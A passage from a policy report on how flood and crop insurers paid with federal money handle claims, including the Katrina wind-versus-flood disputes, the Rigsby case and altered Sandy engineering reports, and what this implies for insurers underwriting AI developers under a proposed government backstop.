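The rise in 2025 came entirely from underpayments, while overpayments fell. RMA gives a margin of error of 2.5, presumably in percentage points, so the change could be due to chance. The figures are also old by the time they appear. The 2025 estimate comes from a sample covering July 2022 through June 2023.

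A low rate is good evidence that most payments are properly documented and correctly calculated, but weaker evidence of good judgment. RMA attributes the errors mainly to mistakes in procedure or calculation and to farmers who report wrong information or lack the records to support what they report. An adjuster who is slightly too generous on every farm but fills in the forms correctly might not affect the rate at all.

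RMA can fine farmers, agents, adjusters and companies that deliberately break its rules, and can bar farmers from most farm programs for up to five years. It has used these powers sparingly. From 2001 through 2004 it imposed 114 sanctions in total, while its data mining flagged about 3,000 farmers a year, though GAO noted that not all of them had done something punishable. For fiscal year 2024 RMA said it had the resources to keep improper payments at a tolerable level, but a year later it said it had "stretched" its staff and information systems to do so.

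These rates would be useful to compare with those in flood insurance, where companies have no capital at risk. FEMA reviewed improper flood payments every year from 2009 through 2019, but the law now requires a review only once every three years. FEMA's audit also starts by checking whether the amount a company paid matches the amount it reported, and a generous estimate would pass that test.

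## How insurers handled claims paid with federal money after Katrina and Sandy

The best evidence of how insurers handle a rush of claims paid with federal money comes from Hurricanes Katrina (2005) and Sandy (2012). After Katrina, critics accused insurers of charging the NFIP for damage they should have covered themselves. After Sandy, homeowners accused them of paying too little. Courts found serious misconduct in individual claims from both storms, but it is much less clear how common such misconduct was.

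### Why an insurer might call wind damage flood damage

Hurricanes damage houses with both wind and water. Ordinary homeowners insurance usually covers wind but excludes flood, while an NFIP policy covers only flood. A WYO company can sell both policies to the same household, and after a hurricane it decides how much of the damage to pay for with its own money and how much to charge to the NFIP.

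When one company handled both the wind and flood policies on a property, it decided how much of the damage to pay for itself and how much to charge to the federal government. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2007), a review of how insurers separated wind damage from flood damage after Katrina, calls this an "inherent conflict of interest". FEMA's contractors did not track how often one company handled both policies, but a FEMA official thought it was probably the majority of cases.

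Suppose a hurricane does $200,000 of damage to a house, half of it by wind, and the adjuster wrongly attributes three quarters of it to flood. The table leaves out deductibles and uses the 3.3% claims fee that FEMA paid at the time of Katrina.

| | Correct division | Too much attributed to flood |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner receives | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| NFIP pays for flood damage | $100,000 | $150,000 |
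| Company pays for wind damage | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Company's fee for the flood claim | $3,300 | $4,950 |

The company gains $51,650 from the mistake. If another insurer had covered the wind damage, the company would have gained only the extra $1,650 in fees.

The homeowner in this example has no reason to complain, because the total is the same. But a homeowner may have reason to complain when the damage exceeds the NFIP's limit of $250,000 for a building. In GAO's example of a house worth $450,000, the owner may not get enough to rebuild if the adjuster attributes all of the damage to flood, and the NFIP pays nothing for temporary housing. If the adjuster attributes the damage to wind, the homeowners policy may cover the whole loss and the owner's living expenses.

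Some homeowners policies gave insurers a further reason to find flood damage. These policies had an "anti-concurrent causation" clause, which excludes damage that flood helped to cause even if wind also contributed, so an insurer that relied on it could refuse to pay for the wind's share.

### What FEMA could not see after Katrina

FEMA collected no information on wind damage. Companies reported only the damage they attributed to flood, and their reporting form gave them no way to record that wind had caused part of the loss. FEMA's contractors also could not see the instructions that companies gave adjusters on telling wind damage from flood damage. When GAO asked some insurers and adjusting firms for these instructions, they refused, citing trade secrets and lawsuits.

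FEMA's reinspections did little to establish whether wind or flood had caused the damage. GAO examined a sample of 740 reinspection files from Katrina and Rita, another hurricane that season. About two thirds of the files did not indicate whether flood alone had caused the damage, and had too little documentation for a reviewer to tell. Another 26% attributed the damage to flood alone. The remaining 8% attributed it to both wind and flood, but a reviewer could not determine how much the wind had caused.

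GAO asked Congress to consider giving FEMA clear authority to obtain the companies' wind claims and their instructions to adjusters. FEMA opposed the idea, arguing that an adjuster lists flood damage item by item and does not need to divide the total among different causes. It said an experienced examiner could use photographs to check whether the company had paid for damage above the waterline.

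This is a reasonable way to check a house that is still standing, but Katrina left only the foundations of some houses. FEMA said that in these cases it was assumed that storm surge had destroyed the house, and flood insurance paid unless there was evidence otherwise. An insurer could therefore leave the NFIP with the whole loss by not looking for evidence of wind damage.

FEMA also objected to the cost of reviewing wind claims and pointed out that it would still have no power over insurers outside the program. GAO replied that FEMA would need the wind claim information only for doubtful claims, and that a company insuring both wind and flood would already have it.

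### How often companies charged the NFIP for wind damage

In December 2007 FEMA wrote that there had been "no documented discovery" of companies mishandling wind and flood damage, but the claim files were not good enough to settle the question. Jadacki (2007), a deputy inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that flood payments had been prompt and had followed the NFIP's terms, but that the files contained little evidence of whether they were fair when both wind and water had damaged a house. According to Claims Journal (2007), the inspector general could not rule out in an interim report that companies had shifted claims to the NFIP.

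Congress ordered the DHS Office of Inspector General to investigate whether insurers had wrongly attributed wind damage to flooding, which led to the report *Hurricane Katrina* (2008). *Our federal government gets it wrong again*, a post on the policyholders' law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, quotes Representative Taylor, who had called for the investigation, as saying that the NFIP had paid for some wind damage in 1.5% of the claims examined. Taylor calculated that if this rate was typical of the more than 165,000 Katrina claims, the NFIP might have paid for wind damage in 2,500 of them, at a cost of more than $500 million.

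The number of claims follows from the percentage, but the cost estimate is probably too high. It implies an overpayment of about $200,000 per claim, when the average Katrina flood payment was about $95,000. At that average, the total overpayment would be about $235 million even if wind had caused all the damage on those claims, though it could be higher if the affected houses had unusually large losses. Taylor also complained that the inspector general had not determined how insurers divided the damage between wind and flood when little physical evidence remained. Insurers could most easily have shifted the cost on those claims, so the 1.5% may be too low.

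### The insurers' defense after Katrina

Insurers had too few adjusters to settle these claims, and many arrived several weeks after the storm, when road crews had already cleared away some of the debris. The worst-hit states waived their usual licensing and training rules to bring in more adjusters. In these conditions, even a careful adjuster with no conflict of interest would have made mistakes.

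FEMA had also told the companies to hurry. Where the damage probably exceeded the policy limit, they could use aerial photographs and flood-depth data instead of visiting the house. They could also skip the visit if only the foundation was left and they knew the size of the house. Homeowners got their money sooner, but nobody looked for signs of wind damage. Some flood payments that later looked suspicious may have resulted from these instructions.

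By the end of 2006, insurers had also paid about $22.4 billion of their own money for Katrina claims other than flood, while the NFIP had paid about $15.7 billion by August 2007. The insurers' total includes claims for cars and businesses, so it is weak evidence of whether they treated homeowners fairly, but they clearly did not push most of the cost of the storm onto the government.

FEMA said that the 2004 and 2005 storms had produced "little complaint and very few lawsuits" relative to the number of claims. That would be good evidence that companies seldom underpaid flood claims, but poor evidence that they seldom overpaid them, because a homeowner who received enough money had no reason to ask which policy it came from.

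### The Rigsby case

Cori and Kerri Rigsby, sisters who adjusted Katrina claims for State Farm, accused the company of charging the NFIP for wind damage. They sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of the award. The trial concerned one house in Biloxi, Mississippi. Its owners, Thomas and Pamela McIntosh, had both a federal flood policy and a homeowners policy from State Farm. State Farm had paid the full $250,000 on the flood policy with NFIP money.

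The law firm Lewis Brisbois summarizes the evidence in *Fifth Circuit Opens The Floodgates* (2015). Rigsby testified that State Farm's trainers had told adjusters to expect water damage because the wind had not been strong. Rigsby and her sister also said that the first engineer to report on the house blamed wind, and that State Farm then obtained a second report giving flood as the cause and left the first out of the file it sent to FEMA. The first report had a note on it reading "DO NOT Pay Bill. DO NOT discuss", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State Farm, Whistleblowers Facing Off At U.S. Supreme Court*.

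The case also depended on how State Farm had estimated the damage. It had used Xactotal, software that values a house from its floor area and construction quality. FEMA allowed such quick estimates only if a house had stood in water for a long time or the flood had washed it off its foundation, and otherwise required a line-by-line estimate. The Fifth Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court that reviewed the verdict, noted evidence that State Farm officials had told adjusters to "manipulate the totals" in Xactotal so that claims reached the policy limit.

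State Farm argued that flood had damaged the house, that its adjusters had acted in good faith and that FEMA had condoned the faster procedures, according to Midpage's summary of *United States Ex Rel. Rigsby v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (2015). In a letter to the appeals court, State Farm added that it could not have known the claim might be false until after it had paid.

In 2013 the jury found that State Farm had submitted a false claim and used a false record, and that the government had lost $250,000. The court tripled that sum and added a penalty, which brought the award to $758,250. The sisters received 30% of the award, or $227,475, and State Farm also had to pay about $2.9 million for their legal fees and expenses.

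The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2015 and let the sisters look for evidence of other false claims. State Farm appealed to the Supreme Court on the ground that the sisters' side had broken the rule that complaints under the False Claims Act must stay secret, or "under seal", for at least 60 days. On December 6, 2016, the Court ruled 8–0 that a breach of the seal does not oblige a court to dismiss the case (SCOTUSblog, *State Farm Fire and Casualty Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby*, 2016). The verdict stood, but the justices did not decide whether State Farm had committed fraud.

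The jury's finding applies to one house. Similar accusations were widespread on the Mississippi coast, but few cases went to trial, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The trial court later let the sisters' remaining claims go ahead in *Rigsby v State Farm* (2021).

The award was large compared with what a company could gain from the fraud. Moving $250,000 of wind damage to a flood policy would save the company up to $250,000. If the only penalty were an award of $758,250, the fraud would be profitable on average as long as the chance of losing in court was below about one in three, or below about 7% if the company also had to pay $2.9 million in the other side's legal fees. But this deterrent depends on someone inside the company coming forward. The appeals court said the sisters had exposed fraud that "might otherwise have gone unnoticed".

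### Altered engineering reports after Sandy

Sandy led to more than 1,000 lawsuits in one federal court in New York. The best-known case concerned Deborah Raimey's house in Long Beach. Her WYO company, Wright National Flood Insurance, hired an engineering firm, U.S. Forensic, to inspect it. The engineer who visited the house reported that it was damaged beyond repair. The firm then revised the report, and Wright told Raimey that settling soil, not the flood, had caused the damage.

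In November 2014, Magistrate Judge Gary Brown found that the firm had issued a "baseless report" that prevented fair consideration of the claim, according to the law blog post *Are baseless and outcome oriented engineering opinions the normal state of affairs*. Brown also penalized Wright's lawyers for what looked like an attempt at concealment (described in JLC's *Judge Slaps Insurance Company Lawyers in Sandy Flood Case*). They had not produced the original report or the marked-up draft, although the court had ordered all defendants to hand over draft reports in February 2014.

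The engineers called the practice of revising each other's reports "peer review". A committee of magistrate judges examined the practice further in *In re Hurricane Sandy Cases* (2014), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, and upheld Brown's finding that it went beyond one engineer and one firm. Two engineers had testified that hundreds of reports went through this review. Their testimony doesn't show that hundreds of reports were wrong, since a second engineer can also correct honest mistakes.

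Homeowners made other accusations that the courts had not yet tested:

| Accusation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A second firm, HiRise Engineering, rewrote two reports to remove extensive storm damage or suggest that it was older | Original and altered reports, and a sworn statement from an inspecting engineer who called one final report a forgery |
| U.S. Forensic named an engineer as the author of two reports on houses he had never inspected, and the people who did inspect them had no New York license | Documents from the homeowners' lawyers |
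| Engineers altered more than 500 reports | A count by homeowners' lawyers, which appears in the ABA Journal's *Were Hurricane Sandy damage reports altered to reduce payments to homeowners* |

The committee said the first two accusations raised important issues "if true" and scheduled a hearing. The federal audit of engineering reports from this period, described earlier, lends some support to the point about licenses.

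The companies denied any plan to underpay. United Policyholders' *Hurricane Sandy victims say damage reports were altered* quotes Wright's president as saying that the company would never press an engineering firm to reach a conclusion, and that it had no reason to be miserly because it earned a fee of 1.5% of the damages. The article also quotes a comparison between the engineers' revisions and a judge's changes to a law clerk's draft opinion. But everyone knows that the judge is responsible for the final opinion, while a homeowner would expect an inspecting engineer's report to give that engineer's view of the damage.

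FEMA shared some of the responsibility. It had rejected appeals from the owners of the two houses in the second accusation. Wright's lawyers also told the court that FEMA's lawyers had explicitly agreed to the defenses Wright raised in the Raimey case.

In March 2015 FEMA asked the insurers for information on Sandy claims so that it could review the claims, engineering reports and expenses, according to *Altered Engineering Reports Lead FEMA to Overhaul Flood Insurance* (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2015).

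### Who paid the lawyers

FEMA normally reimburses WYO companies for their legal costs. After Brown's order, FEMA and the insurers filed more than 100 motions asking the court to reconsider or clarify it. The committee complained that the lawyers had filed hundreds of applications "all at taxpayer expense", apparently without reading the court's first order on draft reports. Homeowners were helping to pay for the lawyers who opposed them, because most of the money comes from premiums rather than taxes.

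Insurers outside the WYO program, which were also defendants in the Sandy cases, set out their position in a two-page letter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York praised the letter and contrasted it with the "barrage" from FEMA and the WYO companies. The insurers outside the program may have written less because no federal program paid their lawyers, but they also had less to argue about, since the order mainly concerned the conduct of a WYO company. Still, one would expect this contrast if reimbursement makes companies less careful about legal costs.

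### Whether audits encouraged underpayment

An insurer could save its own money after Katrina by attributing wind damage to flood, but it had no such reason to underpay flood claims after Sandy. *Insurers accused of rigging Sandy flood claims with slanted reports*, a news article from United Policyholders, noted that the Sandy cases involved no dispute over whether wind or water caused the damage and that the motive was unclear.

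One possible explanation is that FEMA, through its audits, penalizes companies more for overpaying than for underpaying. Under the current rules, a company must repay an overpayment itself, but if it underpays and the homeowner wins an appeal, the NFIP pays the difference. A company that is unsure about a claim might therefore choose the lower figure.

Suppose an adjuster could justify paying either $90,000 or $100,000 on a claim. With a fee of 1.5% of the payment, the company would earn $150 less by paying the lower amount. If it paid the higher amount, it might have to repay the $10,000 difference. If the same repayment rule applied after Sandy, companies would have been better off paying the lower amount whenever the chance of having to repay was above 1.5%.

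In the earlier audit example, FEMA would check 2% to 3.5% of the files of a company with 1,000 claims. If half the reviewers would reject the higher figure, the chance of repayment would be 1% to 1.75% and the expected cost $100 to $175, about the same as the $150 fee. A small company would have a stronger reason to choose the lower figure, because FEMA would check a larger share of its files.

So the penalty could sway a doubtful case, especially at a small company, but it seems too weak to explain why a large one would rewrite an engineer's report. Companies may have feared audits more than these figures justify. After Katrina, Congress and its auditors had focused on whether the NFIP was paying too much for flood damage, and State Farm was still fighting the Rigsby case when Sandy struck.

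The engineers told the court that peer review was standard "across the field of engineering", which is evidence against the audit explanation. If engineers worked the same way for insurers that paid claims with their own money, FEMA's penalties can't be the main cause.

Indifference is a simpler explanation than fear of audits, and it fits the evidence from Sandy at least as well. If a company loses only $150 when it underpays a homeowner by $10,000, and FEMA pays for its lawyers if the homeowner sues, it has little reason to check whether an engineer's report is sound. Engineering firms may also believe that insurers prefer reports that find less damage, whether or not anyone has said so.

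### Errors in both directions

The table below compares three $10,000 errors, using today's fee and repayment rule.

| Error | Immediate effect on the company | Later risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| It charges the NFIP for wind damage that it insures itself | Gains $10,150 | Repayment, or triple damages if it acted knowingly or recklessly |
| It overpays an ordinary flood claim | Gains $150 | Repayment of $10,000 if FEMA finds the error |
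| It underpays a flood claim | Loses $150 | An appeal or lawsuit, usually at the NFIP's expense |

A company with no capital at risk in the flood loss can therefore still overpay or underpay claims, depending on what else it stands to gain or lose. The evidence is stronger for Katrina, where the company had an obvious motive and a jury found fraud in one claim. For Sandy, a court found serious misconduct, but the motive remains uncertain.

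A similar conflict could arise with AI developers if an insurer sold them private cover and also handled claims on a government backstop. Suppose the government paid for losses above $100 million per incident, and a developer's systems caused two losses of $80 million each. The insurer would pay all $160 million if these were separate incidents, but only $100 million if it could treat them as one, leaving the government to pay the other $60 million. The government would need to decide for itself whether the losses were one incident, with full access to the insurer's files on both.

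## What underwriting an AI developer for the government would involve

As of early December 2026, the United States has no government backstop for AI developers and no program that pays private insurers to underwrite them. Such programs have only been proposed, and most of the proposals would rely on insurers for at least part of the work.

### The insurers' role in the proposals

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses.

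Stetler cites crop insurance and "flood reinsurance" as precedents. However, the NFIP does not reinsure anyone, and of the private insurers in the two programs, only the crop insurers share the losses. Stetler's plan looks closer to crop insurance, because the private insurers in the first tier would presumably pay that tier's claims with their own money.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) recommends preparing a federal backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because Congress could not set sensible terms without data on losses. The law would define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Federal money would pay only for losses beyond what the industry's own capital could cover, so insurers and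 developers would still have a financial reason to prevent them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that private insurers provide the first layer of cover and help with pricing, sales and claims, while governments supply most of the money for the largest losses. CSIS, drawing on that report, describes a private layer of roughly $500 million below an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

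In a $50 billion catastrophe, a $500 million private layer would pay 1% of the loss. So even under these plans, insurers would assess a risk whose largest losses fall almost entirely on others, much as crop insurers do with extreme drought.

Two other plans would raise capital elsewhere. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI developers would put their own money at stake, and the mutual would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could replace underwriting, because someone would still have to assess the risk before selling it to investors.

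Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) would ask insurers only for their expertise, through an exercise for AI catastrophes similar to one in the federal terrorism insurance program. In that program, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they and the government would pay. The Treasury's 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider.

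They value insurers' estimates partly because underwriters make such judgments "with money on the line". But terrorism insurers have to pay part of the losses from a real attack, whereas an insurer that excludes AI risks would lose nothing by misjudging an AI scenario. In that respect it would be like a WYO company.

Some of these authors have an interest in the outcome. Trout and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover for AI systems. The nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper promotes independent verification of AI, which the paper also recommends.

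### Insurers' retreat from AI

Insurers have been reducing the AI risks they cover with their own money. According to CSIS, state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and more than 60 insurance groups filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some may not use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. A few specialist insurers offer AI cover, but with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

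The largest developers can get more cover, but not enough for their largest claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. CSIS also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think the worries are exaggerated and expect a market to develop as it did for cyber insurance.

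Insurers returned to flood insurance in 1983 on terms that left all the losses with the government. AI insurers might also prefer a fee to a share of the risk, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to offer them a fee. But if insurers won't risk their own money because they can't work out a price, any price they recommend to the government will be largely a guess.

### The work of examining a developer

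Trout and colleagues write mainly about insuring businesses that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as moving money or changing software with little supervision. They expect insuring AI developers' extreme risks to involve many of the same steps, with more effort spent on preventing losses. The last column below adapts their description to a servicing agent working for a government backstop.

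| Task | Flood insurer | Crop insurer | Servicing agent for an AI backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the risk | Records the building's details | Checks eligibility, then chooses a fund | Tests the models and inspects security and safety practices |
| Estimate extreme losses | Leaves this to FEMA | Leaves this mostly to the Department of Agriculture | Works through disaster scenarios |
| Set the price and conditions | Applies FEMA's | Applies the Department's | Sets or recommends both |
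| Recheck the risk | Seldom needs to | Inspects some farms during the season | Repeats the tests after each major release |
| Settle claims | Inspects the house | Inspects the crop | Works out what the system did and who is responsible |

The insurer could test a model in several ways. Benchmarks are standard tests that make it easy to compare models but are too general for pricing a particular system. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in realistic conditions. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail, for example by tricking it into leaking data, to find out how bad a failure could be. Testers can also feed false information to one AI agent in a group and see whether the mistake spreads.

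The insurer would also examine the company itself. It would ask who manages AI risk, what power they have, how the company controls access to its systems and whether it records near misses. For a developer, the insurer would presumably also need to know who can stop a release and how well the company protects its models from theft.

The quality of this work depends on access to the models. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A government could solve much of this problem by making full access a condition of the backstop. Trout and colleagues suggest the government could also share summary results from its classified tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a biological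 weapon.

For the price, Trout and colleagues give a simple formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The adjustments cover the system's design, the industry that uses it and the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. Red teaming helps to estimate severity, and performance evaluations help to estimate probability. These tests work best for fairly common failures, such as a mistake that a model makes once in a hundred tries. Testers cannot measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

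The insurer could then set conditions or offer a discount for better protection. Cyber insurers take up to 25% off the premium for excellent security. A flood or crop insurer cannot offer such a discount because it does not control the price. In AI cover, setting conditions and discounts could be the insurer's most useful power, since it might prevent a loss rather than just transfer it.

After a loss, the insurer would need detailed logs to work out whether the developer's model, a customer's software or an outside attacker caused it. The insurer would also face unsettled law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

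The law may also change. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November the president's AI task force recommended easing liability. If the backstop covered only a developer's legal liability, the insurer would have to predict the law as well as the technology, because the same accident could cost the government billions of dollars or nothing, depending on whom the courts held responsible.

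### How the differences from flood and crop insurance affect diligence

Nobody has run a program like this, so most of the effects described here are inferences from flood, crop and cyber insurance.

FEMA can catch a WYO company's premium errors by recalculating the premium from the building's details. AI insurance would have no official rate table, so the price would rest on the insurer's judgment, and an auditor could not show by arithmetic that a 1-in-1,000 estimate should have been 1 in 100. Trout and colleagues would like the industry to develop a scoring schedule, similar to the one property insurers use to rate towns' fire protection. A schedule would make the insurer's work easier to check, but it might also encourage insurers to fill it in without investigating further.

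**There is little data on AI losses.** CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Neither figure helps much in estimating the cost of a power grid failure.

Weak underwriting could stay hidden for years. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss to the government at 1 in 1,000, and the government charges the expected loss of $10 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 million, and the government is undercharging by $90 million a year. Even then, there is about a 90% chance that no such loss will occur in the first ten years, so the insurer's record would probably not reveal the mistake. In crop insurance, by contrast, Glauber could compare the insurers' choices with 24 years of results.

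**The program would have a few very large customers.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for supplying AI models to businesses, according to Trout and colleagues. Having so few customers would make oversight much easier. FEMA can check only a small sample of a large insurer's claims, but a government could recheck the underwriting of every major AI developer.

The disadvantage is that insurers might compete for these few customers by being lenient. Suppose the government pays an insurer $5 million a year for each developer it underwrites, and the insurer has three. If the insurer demands expensive safety improvements and one developer leaves for a more lenient one, it loses a third of this income. If it approves the developer and a catastrophe follows, it pays none of the loss. Flood and crop insurers can't compete this way because they can't offer customers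 easier terms.

Cyber insurance suggests that this danger exists even when insurers have capital at risk. According to CSIS, a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, but set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

Trout and colleagues take a more favorable view. They credit better underwriting for the widening gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of cyber insurers, which grew from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020 as ransomware attacks surged. But ranking insurers by their results always produces a gap, and some of it is luck. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years for insured businesses, compared with 250% for the whole economy. This is somewhat better evidence, although businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been more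 careful to begin with.

One way to stop insurers from competing on leniency is to have only one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. But if that insurer were a servicing agent and did poor work, the government would have nobody to replace it with.

A defect in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers of ordinary businesses exclude losses from failures of the underlying model. A backstop for developers could not exclude these losses, because it would exist largely to cover them.

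The insurer would therefore have to look for weaknesses that developers share, such as reliance on the same cloud provider or security software. If a different insurer examined each developer, every insurer might miss a shared weakness, just as FEMA can miss a fault in a vendor's software when it reviews flood insurers separately. It would also be harder to blame any of the insurers, since each could point out that the others had missed the weakness too.

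An AI developer's products change rapidly, whereas a house is much the same when the owner renews the policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy and by about 70% between quarterly tests.

They recommend repeating the technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year, and giving customers time to fix problems. A servicing agent on a flat yearly fee would lose money every time it repeated a test. The developer would also put pressure on it, because a thorough recheck could delay a release. The government could pay separately for each recheck, but the insurer might then do many quick ones.

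### Why an insurer might be careful without capital at risk

There are so few AI developers that everyone would know which insurer had approved the one that caused a catastrophe, and this could badly damage the insurer's other business. Reputation should therefore matter more here than in flood insurance, where hardly anyone notices an overpaid claim. But the threat may seem remote to a manager who expects to have left before any catastrophe, and the insurer could always argue that nobody had foreseen it.

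Firms that test and certify AI systems already depend on their reputations, but they don't insure the risk. Trout and colleagues accept that reputation helps, but think these firms also need a financial stake in the result. They cite an estimate of more than 500 such firms in Britain, few if any of which are certified by the national accreditation body. This shows that customers can't easily tell good firms from bad ones, but it doesn't show that most of the work is poor.

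The government could also refuse to renew a careless insurer's contract. Moving a few AI developers to another insurer would be easier than moving all of a large WYO company's policies, provided the other insurer had the necessary experts. But the government would have to recognize careless work before a catastrophe exposed it.

Professional standards could also help, since actuaries and engineers may do careful work out of pride or to protect their careers. But after Sandy, engineering firms defended rewriting inspectors' reports as standard "peer review". AI testing is a younger profession, and CSIS notes that it has no widely accepted method for expressing a system's risk in terms an underwriter can price. An insurer could follow every existing standard and still miss the most serious danger.

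The best argument is that the insurer's other business might indirectly put its own capital at risk. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in existing policies that do not mention AI. An insurer that examined a developer for the government might also insure hundreds of businesses that use the developer's models. If a defect cost 400 of them $1 million each, and their policies covered it, the insurer would pay $400 million of its own money. The risk of that loss would give it good reason to look for defects. What it learned about the developer would also help it price its own policies.

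But the new exclusions, especially those for failures of the underlying model, are removing this exposure. A rule like FEMA's, which stops insurers from using non-public program data in their private business, would also remove much of the benefit of learning about the developer. The government would have to weigh that benefit against the developer's need to keep its secrets.

### Why it might not be careful

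An examination that is worthwhile for the government could still cost the insurer money. Suppose the insurer could spend $2 million on extra tests that would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.9%. The tests would save the government $10 million a year on average, but an insurer with a fixed fee and no capital at risk would be $2 million worse off. The flood insurer has the same problem with its $500 second inspection, on a much smaller scale.

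Trout (2025) finds that insurers take more care in advance when they offer high limits on catastrophic risks, because waiting to learn from losses would expose them to a very large one. A servicing agent with no capital at risk lacks this incentive, which is a serious problem for any plan to get the benefits of catastrophe insurance by hiring insurers for a fee.

The government could make the insurer liable for careless work, but the insurer could never lose more than it owns, which might be far less than the damage. The government would also have to prove that a careful insurer would have found the problem. As in flood insurance, the threat of liability might mainly encourage the insurer to keep good records. The insurer could run every required test and write a long report while avoiding the questions most likely to upset the developer.

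An insurer would also have a reason not to fail the developer if it needed the developer's data or hoped to sell it other policies. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model developers to get data on how their customers use AI.

These pressures would probably matter most in borderline cases. Even an insurer with nothing at stake would probably reject a developer with almost no security, because the mistake of covering it would be obvious afterward. The insurer would be less likely to insist on another month of testing for a developer that had passed the standard checks and wanted to release its model that week.

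## How much of the loss an insurer must bear to check carefully

An insurer that bears part of a loss has a financial reason to prevent it, but its share must be large enough that checking saves it more than checking costs. A simple formula gives the smallest share that would make a particular check worthwhile. Studies of mortgages and pandemic loans, and the practice of nuclear insurers, suggest that such incentives matter, though reputation and program rules matter too.

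### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs an insurer c a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss L from p0 to p1. The insurer bears a share s of the loss. Without the check, it expects to lose s × p0 × L a year. With the check, it expects to lose s × p1 × L and also has to pay c. The check is worthwhile for the insurer if:

s × (p0 − p1) × L ≥ c

An insurer that bears 25% of the loss will pay only for checks that prevent at least $4 of expected losses for every $1 they cost. If it bears 5%, the minimum rises to $20, and if it bears none, no check is worth paying for from its point of view.

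Suppose an AI developer could cause a $10 billion loss, and extra tests costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that loss from 1.0% to 0.8%. The tests would reduce the average loss by $20 million a year, so they are well worth doing. But the insurer will pay for them only if it bears at least 25% of the loss, or $2.5 billion.

Few insurers could absorb a loss that large from one customer. If this insurer would fail after losing $200 million, the tests save it only 0.2% of that, or $0.4 million a year. It would be $4.6 million a year better off without them, whatever share of the loss its contract assigns it.

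The result is very different for a smaller, more frequent loss. In the second column below, the tests cost the same and save the same amount on average.

| | Extreme loss | Moderate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | $10 billion | $400 million |
| Yearly chance without the tests | 1.0% | 10% |
| Yearly chance with the tests | 0.8% | 5% |
| Average saving for everyone | $20 million a year | $20 million a year |
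| Cost of the tests | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Smallest share that makes the tests worthwhile | 25% | 25% |
| That share in dollars | $2.5 billion | $100 million |
| Average saving for an insurer that can lose at most $200 million | $0.4 million a year | Up to $10 million a year |

An insurer with $200 million to lose would pay for the tests against the moderate loss, but not for those against the extreme one. Capital at risk therefore gives insurers good reason to test for moderate losses but little reason to test for extreme ones. Even with the $500 million private layer in some proposals for AI cover, the tests against the extreme loss would be worth only $1 million a year to the insurers.

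Some checks reduce both kinds of loss. Better control over who can use a developer's models may prevent a common data leak as well as a rare disaster, and an insurer might pay for this just to prevent the leak. It has less reason to pay for checks that matter only for a disaster, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

An insurer with too little capital might also be eager to take the contract. If the $10 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair premium for covering a quarter of it is $25 million a year. An insurer that can lose only $200 million expects to pay about $2 million a year, because it would go bankrupt before it paid the rest. The government would therefore have to confirm that the insurer had the full $2.5 billion.

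### Mortgages that lenders could sell

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage lenders sold many of the loans they made. In securitization, a company bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments, so the investors lose money if borrowers default. If selling loans makes lenders less careful, loans that are easier to sell should default more often.

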